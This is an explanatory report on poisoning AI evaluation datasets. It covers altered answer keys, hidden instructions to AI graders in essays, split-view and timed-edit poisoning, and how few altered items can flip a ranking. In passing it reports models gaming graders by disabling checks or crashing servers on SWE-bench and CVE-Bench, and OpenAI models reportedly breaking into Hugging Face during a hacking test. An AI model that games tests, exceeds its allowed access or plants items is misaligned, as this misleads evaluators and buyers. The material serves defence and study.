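# Data poisoning in evaluation datasets: how planted test items corrupt automated assessment

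## Evaluation datasets, automated grading and what counts as poisoning

An evaluation dataset is the material used to assess an AI system or a piece of human work. It consists of the questions, the reference answers, the marked examples that show a grader how to mark, and the code that turns responses into scores. AI researchers usually call such a dataset a benchmark and use it to compare language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots and coding assistants. People's work is now assessed in similar ways. NCIEA (2026), a US non-profit that advises on school testing, notes that language models supplement older scoring software for students' open-ended answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists AI-assisted review among the current uses of automated grading.

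Data poisoning in an evaluation dataset means deliberately planting or altering some of its contents so that the assessment gives a wrong result or does some other harm. Automation makes this harder to detect. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines an automated evaluation as one in which no human directly judges whether the response to each item is correct. Software applies the same key or instructions to every response, so anyone who controls a small part of the dataset can change the outcome without altering the system or essay being assessed.

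### One item, from question to decision

A hypothetical buyer uses a 500-item test to choose between two AI systems, A and B. The test has 300 multiple-choice questions, 100 programming tasks and 100 requests for a written explanation, and each item scores 1 or 0. System A gets 400 items right (80.0%) and system B gets 390 (78.0%). The buyer's pass mark is 80%, so A just passes and B just fails. Each item is worth 0.2 percentage points, and A leads by ten items.

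One of the multiple-choice questions gives a train's departure as 14:40 and its arrival as 16:05, and asks how long the journey takes. The curator (whoever assembles, maintains or publishes the dataset) offers four options and records "85 minutes" in the answer key. The buyer's software sends the question to both systems, stores their responses, extracts the option each one chose and compares it with the key. The buyer is trusting that the question has a single right answer, that the key contains it, that this copy of the file is the one the curator published, and that the software correctly identifies the chosen option in a longer response. If someone changes the key to "95 minutes", the software reports no error, because the comparison still works as designed, but a system that answers correctly loses a mark and one that answers incorrectly may gain one.

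A programming item on the same subject might ask for a function that returns the minutes between two clock times. There are many correct ways to write it, so the curator supplies a test program, which runs the function on several pairs of times and checks the results. A function that subtracts the earlier clock reading from the later one handles 14:40 to 16:05 correctly, but for a train that leaves at 23:50 and arrives at 00:10 it returns minus 1,420 instead of 20. The function fails only if the test program includes a journey past midnight. Whoever writes the test program in effect decides which functions count as correct, and the buyer seldom reads the program.

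The third kind of item requires an explanation, suitable for a ten-year-old, of how to work out a journey time. An answer key or test program can't grade this, so the software passes the response to an AI grader, a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares responses. Much of the literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge". The buyer now relies on the grader to be competent and to follow only the buyer's instructions.

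The software then combines the marks. The International Network warns that the method of combination affects what the test measures. If each system tries every item five times, an evaluator can credit an item when any attempt succeeds, when most attempts succeed, or in proportion to the successes, and this choice can change which system ranks higher. Evaluators who average the marks also assume, though they rarely say so, that any remaining mistakes in the test affect A and B about equally. That assumption is often tolerable when the mistakes are accidental, but it is a poor one when an attacker planted them, because the attacker can choose items on which A and B differ.

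Some rankings have no answer key at all. A pairwise leaderboard collects votes: a visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous responses and picks the better one. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, describe the usual way of turning such votes into a ranking, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system a strength, written ξ, and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

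P(A preferred to B) = e^ξ_A / (e^ξ_A + e^ξ_B).

The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and ranks the systems by them. If A's strength exceeds B's by 0.4, the formula predicts that A wins about 60% of their matchups. Because the fit uses every vote, A's rank also depends on votes between other systems. The operator of such a leaderboard therefore trusts everyone who votes or chooses a prompt.

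### What an AI grader receives and returns

Al Masoud and colleagues write an AI grader as a function, R = P_θ(X_n, C), where X_n is the set of n responses being graded, C is the context the evaluator supplies, θ is the language model's parameters (the numbers set by its training), and R is the verdict. The three forms of AI grading correspond to different values of n.

When given one response (n = 1), the grader returns a single score. A sample template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks it to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning first and then a whole number. The buyer's software would extract that number and might count 7 or more as a correct answer. Single scores also suit schoolwork, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where a grader scores one student's solution against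 a reference answer and a rubric (a scale with criteria for each level), and a missing intermediate step can lose the student part of the credit.

With two responses, the grader makes a pairwise choice, and with more than two it can return a ranked list. The choice between single scores, pairwise choices and ranked lists depends partly on how much grading each requires. Pairwise preferences can run in a circle, with essay X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, so an evaluator who wants a dependable order may have to compare every pair. Ten essays need ten single scores but 45 comparisons, or 90 if the grader sees each pair in both orders, which is common practice because graders tend to favour a response for its position. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports from earlier work that pairwise choices agree better with human judges but are more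 influenced by superficial traits such as length and tone, while single scores are more vulnerable to responses written to fool the grader. A ranked list gives the grader the most material for comparison in one pass.

The contents of the grader's prompt matter at least as much as the form. *JudgeStealer* (2026) lists the usual contents: the original question, one or more responses, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. Al Masoud and colleagues add worked examples, which pair a sample response with the mark it deserves. The grader uses these examples to mark the next response without any change to its parameters, so a few false ones can shift its standard. A false reference answer has a similar effect. Evaluators supply references mainly for factual questions on which the grader's own knowledge may be unreliable, and there the grader is presumably least likely to detect a wrong reference.

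The grader receives the evaluator's instructions and criteria in the same stretch of text as the response written by the system or student under assessment. Prompt injection, in which a language model follows text inside the material it is processing as if its operator had written it, exploits this mixture.

### What counts as poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows standard security usage in defining poisoning attacks as interference with a model's training rather than its evaluation. The taxonomy has a category called testing data control, but it covers attackers who alter a working model's inputs to make the model err. When the answer key is corrupted, the model may correctly answer "85 minutes" and still be marked wrong.

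Other authors have started to fill the gap. *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, places data-integrity risks in testing as well as in development and operation. The nearest technical term is "adversarial benchmark", which Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) define in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* as a benchmark that someone has deliberately built or modified to serve an attacker's purpose. However, their attacks work only when a developer trains on the attacker's data, and they set aside cases in which corrupted data is used only for evaluation, which are the cases that matter most to the buyer with the 500-item test.

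A workable definition is therefore wider: a person poisons evaluation data by deliberately placing or altering a test item, label, vote or submission so that the assessment gives a wrong result or does other harm. Several related problems produce similar symptoms but fall outside this definition.

Unlike poisoning training data, which changes the system, poisoning evaluation data changes the measurement and may leave the system unchanged. However, developers sometimes train on a test to raise their scores, and a planted item can then corrupt the measurement first and the next system later.

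Leakage is a more familiar problem with benchmarks than poisoning. In leakage, the items are sound, but the system has had improper access to them or their answers. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes three channels: public test material that a model may have seen in training, answers that a system can look up during the test, and reference answers that slip into the prompts or the surrounding software. Leakage can be deliberate, and it can mislead a buyer as badly as poisoning does. Fresh, secret questions help against leakage, but keeping an answer key secret doesn't correct an error planted in it, and fewer people can notice the error.

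Honest error is harder to separate from poisoning, because a mistaken answer key and a deliberately altered one can be identical. Wu and colleagues recount that the research organisation Epoch AI revised its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath after an internal review found errors in part of the data, a case that involved no attacker. The curator repairs the key either way, but has strong reason to suspect the same contributor's other items only if the error was planted. Settling the question usually takes provenance, the record of who wrote, labelled and changed an item and when, because the item itself does not reveal anyone's intention.

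The last related problem is cheating by the system under test. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define this as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds the answer somewhere it should not, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, models succeeded by disabling checks in at least 0.2% of the logs. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a security test, they succeeded in at least 4.8% of the logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting a particular flaw in it, as the task required.

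Such cheating can involve tampering with files, which brings it close to poisoning. It is cheating when a system finds a careless gap during its own test run, and poisoning when a person builds the gap into the scoring code beforehand, knowing that one system will exploit it. Good isolation limits the damage from cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, keeps hidden inputs, correct answers and a clean copy of the checking code in a separate verifier that the tested systems cannot edit. Its audit covered all 2,912 trials by 14 models and set eight scores to zero for exploits, and no model changed rank. Isolation does little about a planted gap, however, because a separate verifier would still run a poisoned checking program.

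### When the person assessed can plant

An attacker can poison the automated grading of essays and scientific papers without access to the curator's files or the answer key. The submission is itself test material, because it goes into the grader's prompt beside the rubric, and the person with the most to gain from the mark writes all of it. A student can, for example, hide an instruction to the grader in an essay.

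The harm can extend beyond that student's mark, depending on how the grader works. If the grader scores each essay separately, a planted instruction directly affects only one result. If the grader ranks thirty essays in a single prompt, each place the dishonest essay gains pushes another student down.

### What an attacker may want

The 500-item test can serve quite different purposes for an attacker, and a wrong winner is only one of them.

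| Aim | What the attacker might do to the 500-item test | Who might want this |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one system | Add questions on subjects that B handles unusually well | B's developer or investors |
| Lower a rival | Change the key on questions that A answers correctly | A competitor of A |
| Hide a defect | Reword the few items that would expose it | A developer with a known fault |
| Discredit the test | Plant glaring errors, then publicise them | Anyone the test embarrasses |
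| Carry harmful data into later development | Write items that teach an unsafe habit to systems trained or tuned on them | Someone who wants a hidden weakness in future systems |

Money can explain the first two aims. Fleisig and colleagues point out that rankings influence which model people use, how companies advertise, where funding goes and, ultimately, developers' revenue. Even with only two systems in the test, raising B's score differs from lowering A's because of the pass mark. An attacker who makes A lose a single item makes it fail, even though A still leads. An attacker may also seek a high rank to spread a malicious model. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) treats leaderboards as trusted distribution channels through which an attacker can get many people to adopt such a model.

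Hiding a defect may barely change the total score. Suppose five of the 500 items check whether a system gives dangerous advice about medicines. Together they are worth one percentage point, and a buyer who sees only "80%" cannot tell how the system did on them. An attacker who wants to discredit the test, by contrast, wants people to find the errors. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish integrity attacks, which make a system's output serve the attacker's purpose, from availability attacks, which deprive others of its service. By analogy, destroying confidence in a sound test is an availability attack, because the buyer can no longer use it to compare A with B.

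Unlike attacks with other aims, poisoning meant to influence later systems can leave the benchmark's scores accurate. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studies coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) that use benchmark results to rewrite their own tools and instructions. The attacker controls only the benchmark and its scoring, and either publicly releases a new benchmark or circulates an altered copy of a known one. The attacker wants later versions of the agent to write insecure code on ordinary tasks. A curator who looked only for suspicious jumps in the ranking could miss such an attack.

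## How planted items get into an evaluation dataset

An attacker who wants to raise a system's score or hide its defects first has to get an item into the test. Students and authors who hide instructions in their own work skip this step, but other attackers have to get past the curator, and the difficulty depends on where the curator finds test items.

### Open calls for questions

Some curators invite outsiders to write questions, so an attacker needs only an account and enough knowledge to write a plausible one. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered questions this way for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 public questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) count nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone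 whose question they accepted.

Each contributor had to supply a question, its answer, a detailed explanation, a name and an institutional affiliation. Software then put the question to several leading language models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since a model can pick the right option by chance. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

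This first check selects for false answer keys as well as difficulty. The software decides whether a model failed by comparing its response with the contributor's answer. If a contributor enters a false answer to an easy question, the models that answer correctly appear to fail, and the question looks hard. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had false keys and all 1,400 of them passed, they would make up almost 11% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers.

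The human reviewers were therefore the main obstacle to planted questions. They held graduate degrees in their fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes and told reviewers not to worry about verifying an answer if that would take longer than five minutes. For a research-level question, that often means judging whether the answer and explanation seem plausible. The instructions let reviewers mark a question "Unsure" if they found the submitter suspicious or doubted the answer. In a second round, organisers and specially trained reviewers read the earlier feedback and chose the best questions.

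Before release, the organisers ran two audits of 200 questions each, treating a low acceptance rate for an author's other submissions as one warning sign. After publication, they invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. From the second audit, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18% disagreement, which would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question.

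Phan and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the difficulty of checking research-level questions, and they report no sabotage. But 15.4% of the 2,500 questions is 385, and a dozen false ones from an attacker would be hard to pick out among them. The organisers later accepted more questions for a private set, which outsiders cannot see and so cannot report errors in.

Companies' internal tests may be open to a subtler version. In the blog post *The Eval-Set Poison Pill*, Pan, a practitioner, describes a contributor who submits examples that a product's current instructions handle well and any revision would fail. Every revision then looks worse, so the contributor's preferred instructions stay in place. Pan says researchers have found this pattern in several public benchmarks but names none of them, so the claim still needs checking.

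### Annotators

Curators often pay annotators, on contract or through crowdsourcing sites, to write labels or grade responses. A dishonest annotator can plant a false answer just by submitting it, because the curator has asked the annotator to decide what the answer is.

The usual check is to give some items to several annotators and measure how often they agree. This misses errors in items that only one person labelled. If three annotators each label the same 890 items and one of them labels another 110 alone, the agreement statistic is calculated only from the 890, so that annotator could mislabel all 110 without changing it. Curators who check only a sample have a similar problem if annotators can guess which items are in it.

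Pan describes a team whose product kept passing its test while customer satisfaction fell. One annotator had graded 11% of the items and had been too lenient about the fault the team was trying to fix. Pan attributes this to drifting standards rather than malice and does not identify the team or the data. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) lists annotation among the places where governments, criminals, competitors and insiders could plausibly plant material, although the memorandum is mainly about training data. There seems to be no confirmed public case of an annotator deliberately corrupting a test set.

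### Hosted files and altered copies

Many curators publish their datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Editing a dataset there requires its owner's login or an access token, a string of characters that lets software act for an account. People sometimes leave these tokens in public files. In November 2023 the security firm Lasso began searching for them on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 1,681 valid ones. SecurityWeek reports that 655 users' tokens allowed changes to repositories, including repositories belonging to several prominent companies. According to The Decoder, the researchers could have altered 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads. Lasso warned about poisoned training data, but the same access would also let someone change the answer key in an evaluation dataset.

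An intruder may also get in through the platform itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that July which began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, letting the intruder run code on Hugging Face's machines, collect credentials and move through several internal clusters over a weekend. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that OpenAI later admitted its own models had carried out the break-in while taking an internal test of hacking ability.

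Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, according to Hugging Face, five of the customer datasets involved had names and files suggesting benchmark challenges and solutions. This looks more like a search for answers, which would be leakage, than an attempt to plant false ones. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public datasets and has fixed the two flaws.

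That break-in may be the closest documented case to tampering with hosted test data. There are records of exposed credentials and intrusions, but apparently no confirmed case of someone altering a hosted answer key to change scores. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because researchers have mostly looked for other kinds of attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks on a model's training, so it would exclude a tampered test.

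An attacker without credentials can publish an altered copy of a dataset under a similar name. Dead links give people a reason to look for copies. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, a 2026 survey of datasets for testing recommendation software, found 186 with an identifiable source. Of the links to these datasets, 12.4% were broken and 1.6% led to unofficial mirrors. A convincing fake can also attract attention quickly. The blog AI Shield Daily (2026) reports that a fake repository containing malicious software, rather than test questions, briefly topped Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads, though bots had probably inflated the count.

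A user can detect an altered copy by computing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the original's. This works only if the curator has published the hash somewhere the attacker cannot edit.

### Links whose content changes

Many curators can't distribute images and videos because of copyright and storage costs, so they publish a list of links and labels, and users download the content themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this in datasets used for training.

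Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, each paired with a label or caption for the content at that address. Whoever controls an address can change its content after the curator looks at it and before a user downloads it, even though the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

The simplest way to gain control is to buy a domain whose owner has stopped paying for it. In 2022 the researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets and counted the images on expired domains that were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01%, or roughly 40,000, of the about 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. To find out whether anyone still downloaded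 these datasets, the researchers bought some of the domains, returned only error messages and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

In a test, this attack would make the answer key wrong without changing it. If an attacker replaces the image at a link labelled "heron" with a photograph of a stork, a system that correctly answers "stork" is marked wrong.

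Carlini and colleagues also studied attackers who control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism quickly, but dataset builders use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when the software copied it. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach article i:

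t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev).

Here t_0 is when the new snapshot starts, t_0,prev is when the previous one started, and t_i,prev is when the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot began at midnight and reached the article at 09:10, and the new one begins at 00:30, the attacker should expect the new one to reach the article at about 09:40. The researchers' predictions were usually within half an hour.

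A malicious Wikipedia edit fails if it is made after the snapshot software copies the article, or if an editor reverts it before then. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from records of past edits that 6.5% of well-timed edits would enter the English snapshot. Their timing assumptions were cautious, but account bans and limits on editing would lower the figure. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison. A reading test built from a poisoned snapshot would contain the false passage, and perhaps an answer key based on it.

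The researchers found no sign that anyone had used expired domains in this way. They checked two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images, and the closest case was a domain owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. After the researchers warned them, the curators of six datasets added hashes of their images. Checking the hashes excludes substituted images, but it also excludes images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The builder of a training set may tolerate such losses, but losing two-thirds of the items in a test effectively changes what it measures.

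#### Current benchmarks

Curators still distribute benchmarks as links, particularly for video. *CineMME* (2026), *HAPACT* (2026), *PlaylistEval* (2026) and *StreamArena* (2026) all release annotations with YouTube links or identifiers instead of the videos. A July 2026 audit of *CineMME*'s 975 source videos found 50 unavailable, which removed 25 of 1,600 multiple-choice questions and 33 of 546 videos used for locating events. *MR. Video* (2025) reports that four videos from LVBench, an older benchmark, had disappeared by March 2025.

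These benchmarks therefore share the underlying weakness, since the evaluator may not see what the curator saw. But the expired-domain attack doesn't carry over directly, because YouTube gives each upload its own identifier and an outsider cannot buy one that is no longer in use. The more likely attacker is the uploader, or someone who takes over the uploader's account. For instance, trimming ten seconds from the start of a video would make every later timestamp in the answer key wrong by ten seconds. An audit that checks only whether a video is available would not detect this.

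Planted items can also enter a dataset when lost videos are replaced. *StreamArena* redirects dead links to archived copies, so someone has to judge whether each copy is equivalent to the original. It lists every substitution, which at least lets users check them.

Datasets that link to ordinary websites, such as the labelled image collection Incidents1M, remain closer to the 2023 case. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M that guards against partial files and error pages disguised as images. This step confirms that an image arrived intact, but not that it is the image the annotators labelled.

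Some tests send AI agents to live websites, whose content can change at any time. *TimeWarp* (2026) warns that such changes can make the expected answer unreliable. The KNOWS benchmark depends on 23 web addresses and has 20 tasks whose reference answers come from websites. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), its maintainers promise to check these by hand periodically and to archive each version of the benchmark. An attacker who can edit one of the pages could do so just after a check. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reduces its dependence on any one site by letting agents choose their sources and grading only the information they return. The maintainers of both benchmarks are planning for ordinary changes to websites, and neither group reports an attack.

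### Questions written by AI or taken from users

Curators can also have a language model write the questions. *YourBench* (2025) presents software that generates a test from a set of documents. An attacker might plant a false statement or a hidden instruction in one of the documents and wait for the model to turn it into an item. Checking each question against its source would catch facts the model invented but not a false statement copied from the source.

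The closest experiment, in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), concerns training data. Researchers trained a smaller model on a capable "teacher" model's recorded examples of how to use tools and websites. They planted instructions in a tool or in a web page's code, which caused the teacher to include harmful actions in its examples. The smaller model learned to take those actions when it encountered the same planted text. It also got better at its ordinary tasks, so the poisoned data looked useful. Planted text could credibly get into AI-written tests the same way, but nobody appears to have demonstrated this.

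Other tests draw on real requests from a product's users, so any user can contribute a potential item. Random sampling is a strong obstacle to planting items this way. If a curator picks 500 items at random from a million conversations, an attacker who contributed 2,000 of them can expect 2,000/1,000,000 × 500 = 1 item in the test. If the curator instead picks the 500 only from conversations that users have marked as failures, and there are 10,000 of these, including all 2,000 of the attacker's, the expected number rises to 100.

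The attacker controls only the questions, because the curator normally has someone else write the answers. Public voting sites lack this safeguard, because visitors also judge the responses. Planting test items through user traffic is still only a proposal, with no documented case or experiment.

### A benchmark built by the attacker

An attacker who publishes a benchmark does not have to get planted items past an outside curator. The hard part is persuading other people to use it. Wu and colleagues consider attackers who control the test questions, the accompanying training data, or both. Their attacks depend on developers training on this material.

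### The routes compared

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Main obstacle | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call for questions | A contributor account and a convincing question | Expert review and later audits | Plausible from the review rules that Phan and colleagues describe; no confirmed case |
| Annotators | Paid labelling work | Comparison with other annotators | Weak: an unsourced account of accidental bias from Pan |
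| Edit to a hosted dataset | An owner's token or a flaw in the platform | Account and platform security | Access shown in 2023; platform break-in observed in 2026; no confirmed change to test data |
| Altered copy | An account on a hosting site | Comparison with the original's hash | Fake repositories observed; altered tests only proposed |
| Expired domain | The price of the domain | Published hashes | Strong for access to training datasets, from Carlini and colleagues; no malicious use found |
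| Timed Wikipedia edit | Permission to edit articles | Quick reversion by editors | Moderate: estimated from past edits, never carried out by the researchers |
| Changed video or live page | Control of the account or page | Maintainers' checks | Ordinary losses observed; malicious changes only proposed |
| AI-written questions | Text in a source document | Review of the finished questions | Similar attack shown on training data in *Malice in Agentland* |
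| User traffic or voting sites | An ordinary user account | Sampling, and answers written by others | Proposed for test items |
| Attacker's own benchmark | Ability to publish it and attract users | Users' scrutiny | Harm after adoption shown in experiments, including those of Wu and colleagues |

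## How far a few planted items can move a score or a ranking

Most routes into an evaluation dataset let an attacker plant only a few items. On a test with an answer key, those items can change a score by at most their share of the total points.

### Limits for a test with an answer key

Suppose a test has n items, each worth 1/n of the score, and an attacker corrupts k of them. Each corrupted item can change a system's mark from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, so the system's accuracy moves by at most

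k/n.

The gap between two systems can move twice as far. On a single item, A's mark minus B's is 1 if only A is right, 0 if their marks are equal and −1 if only B is right. If A chose the correct option and B chose a wrong one, an attacker who puts B's option in the key takes a mark from A and gives one to B. The difference falls from 1 to −1, so over k items the gap moves by at most

2k/n.

In the buyer's 500-item test, five such changes erase A's lead of 10 items, or 2 percentage points, by turning scores of 400 and 390 into 395 each. A sixth change puts B ahead. In general, to reverse a ranking, the attacker needs the smallest whole number of changes greater than half the lead, counted in items.

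Someone who can only add or delete items has about half as much power. Adding a question that B gets right and A gets wrong closes the gap by one item instead of two, and so does deleting a question that only A got right. B therefore needs 11 such changes to overtake A instead of six.

An attacker can reach these limits only by knowing how both systems answer. If someone corrupts five keys at random, most will be for questions that both systems get right. On average, A loses 4 marks and B loses 3.9, so the gap between them changes by only 0.1 marks.

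Even a large number of odd items can leave a ranking intact if they affect every system alike. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models on 3,691 items, first in the original wording and then in paraphrase. A check for leakage flagged 215 items, almost 6% of the total, but rewording had made these questions harder or easier for models in general, and removing them did not change the ranking. An effect confined to one model did change its rank. A model that the researchers had deliberately trained on questions from GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell 17 places on that test when they switched to paraphrases.

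The number of planted items an attacker needs also depends on how close the models' scores already are. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable combinations of prompt wording, option order and scoring method. Two models took first place in 24 of the 26 settings between them, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 items. Overturning leads of that size would take about 91 and 50 altered answer keys. In the other two settings, the winners led by one item and by three, so one or two altered keys would have been enough.

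Parupudi also found that one model's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89% depending on the setting. Honest choices about how to run a test can therefore change a score far more than five planted items can, so a surprising result is weak evidence of tampering.

### Why a confidence interval does not cover planted items

Evaluators who report uncertainty usually start from the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary from one sample of questions to another. For items marked 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

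SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy. For system A this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Five corrupted keys can lower A's accuracy by only one point, which is well inside that interval, but the interval doesn't account for them. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited population of similar questions, and the interval measures the uncertainty from that draw. Chance can favour either system, and its effect would change with a fresh set of questions. Planted items shift the score in the direction the attacker wants every time someone runs the test. If A loses five marks to them, its reported accuracy becomes 79% and its interval becomes 75.4% to 82.6%, which is almost the same width as before.

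A bigger test can make the false result look more certain. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, but the bias doesn't shrink if the attacker controls a fixed share of the items. Suppose 1% of the items are corrupt, which can bias the score by up to one point. With 500 items, that bias is smaller than the standard error. With 50,000 items, the standard error is 0.18 points, so a one-point bias is more than five standard errors, and the confidence interval can exclude the score that A would have earned on a clean test.

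Miller recommends comparing two systems with a paired analysis, which calculates the standard error from the difference between their marks on each question. Suppose that only A is right on 40 of the 500 items and only B is right on 30. The standard error of A's lead is then 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 if the buyer treats the two scores as unrelated. Even so, the interval for the lead runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points. A careful buyer would conclude that this test can't show which system is better. Six altered keys would not change that conclusion, but they would change the choice of a buyer who picks whichever system is ahead.

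Such buyers are probably common. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that most published evaluations give a score without an error bar. Those with error bars may understate the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

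Treating related questions as independent can make a score look more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error three times as large. Grouping can also multiply the effect of tampering. The mathematics test MGSM consists of 250 problems, each translated into ten languages, so one false answer entered before translation could corrupt ten of its 2,500 items.

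### Averages over categories

The k/n limit assumes that all items count equally. Often they don't, because many benchmarks have categories of different sizes, and some evaluators calculate the accuracy in each category and then average the results. With C categories, an item in a category of n_c items is worth

1/(C × n_c)

of the total. If the buyer averaged the three parts of the 500-item test this way, each of the 100 programming tasks would be worth 0.33 points and each of the 300 multiple-choice questions only 0.11. Five corrupted test programs could then move the gap by 3.3 points instead of 2.

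MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 14,042 questions across 57 subjects of very different sizes. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) lists exactly 100 questions for each of ten subjects, including abstract algebra, and 1,534 for professional law.

| Method of averaging | Value of one abstract algebra item | Value of one professional law item |
|---|---|---|
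| Over all 14,042 items | 0.0071 points | 0.0071 points |
| Over the 57 subjects | 0.0175 points | 0.0011 points |

When the evaluator averages over subjects, an algebra item counts about 15 times as much as a law item. An attacker who alters 20 answer keys in the small subjects can move the gap between two systems by up to 0.70 points, while 20 changes in professional law would move it by at most 0.05. If every item counted equally, 20 changes anywhere in the test would move the gap by at most 0.28 points. The attacker could spread the 20 changes across the ten smallest subjects, two in each, so that no subject had more than 2% of its answers wrong. Honest error could easily explain that rate.

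Alzahrani and colleagues average over all the questions, while Oh (2026), in *Position*, analyses an MMLU ranking that averages over subjects. Oh calculates a breakdown point for each pair of models, the smallest share of subjects whose removal would reverse their order. By the usual convention, a result is fragile if this share is 0.2 or less, which for MMLU means 11 subjects or fewer.

Many of the comparisons depended on a small group of subjects. Oh also checked the size and consistency of each lead. The share of comparisons that failed at least one of these three checks was highest among the top ten models. It stayed about the same whether Oh used seven subjects or all 57, so adding more categories may offer little protection. Oh studied results that had not been tampered with, but an attacker could use the same calculation to find the subjects that a rival's lead depends on, and then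 look for small ones among them.

### Pass marks and scores with no maximum

When a test has a pass mark, the number of corrupted items needed to change a system's result depends on its distance from that mark rather than its lead over a rival. A system m items above the mark fails after m + 1 corrupted items, so system A, which is exactly at the mark, fails after one. Raising B from 390 to the pass mark would take ten, more than the six needed to put it ahead of A.

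The k/n limit also depends on every mark lying between 0 and 1. Some evaluations measure time, cost or profit, which have no natural maximum. If A averages 20 seconds over 500 tasks and an attacker replaces one with a task that takes A three hours, the average rises to almost 42 seconds. A time limit for each task would prevent this, and so would reporting the median.

A few data points can also change a result without an attacker. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, re-examined several well-known economics studies. In a study of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated average effect on household profit was positive or negative. In a study of cash payments to poor families, removing extreme values did not necessarily make the results less sensitive, so it is not a dependable fix.

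### How much one vote counts

On a pairwise leaderboard, how much one vote moves a score depends on the other votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between their strengths, ξ_A − ξ_B. The software therefore fixes one system's strength, for example at zero, and finds the values of the others that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two systems, if A wins 510 of 1,000 votes, the fitted difference is ln(510/490), or about 0.04. Reversing 11 of A's wins would put B ahead, but it would take 21 deletions to do the same, because a reversal changes the margin by two votes and a deletion changes it by one. Altering an answer key does more than removing a question for the same reason.

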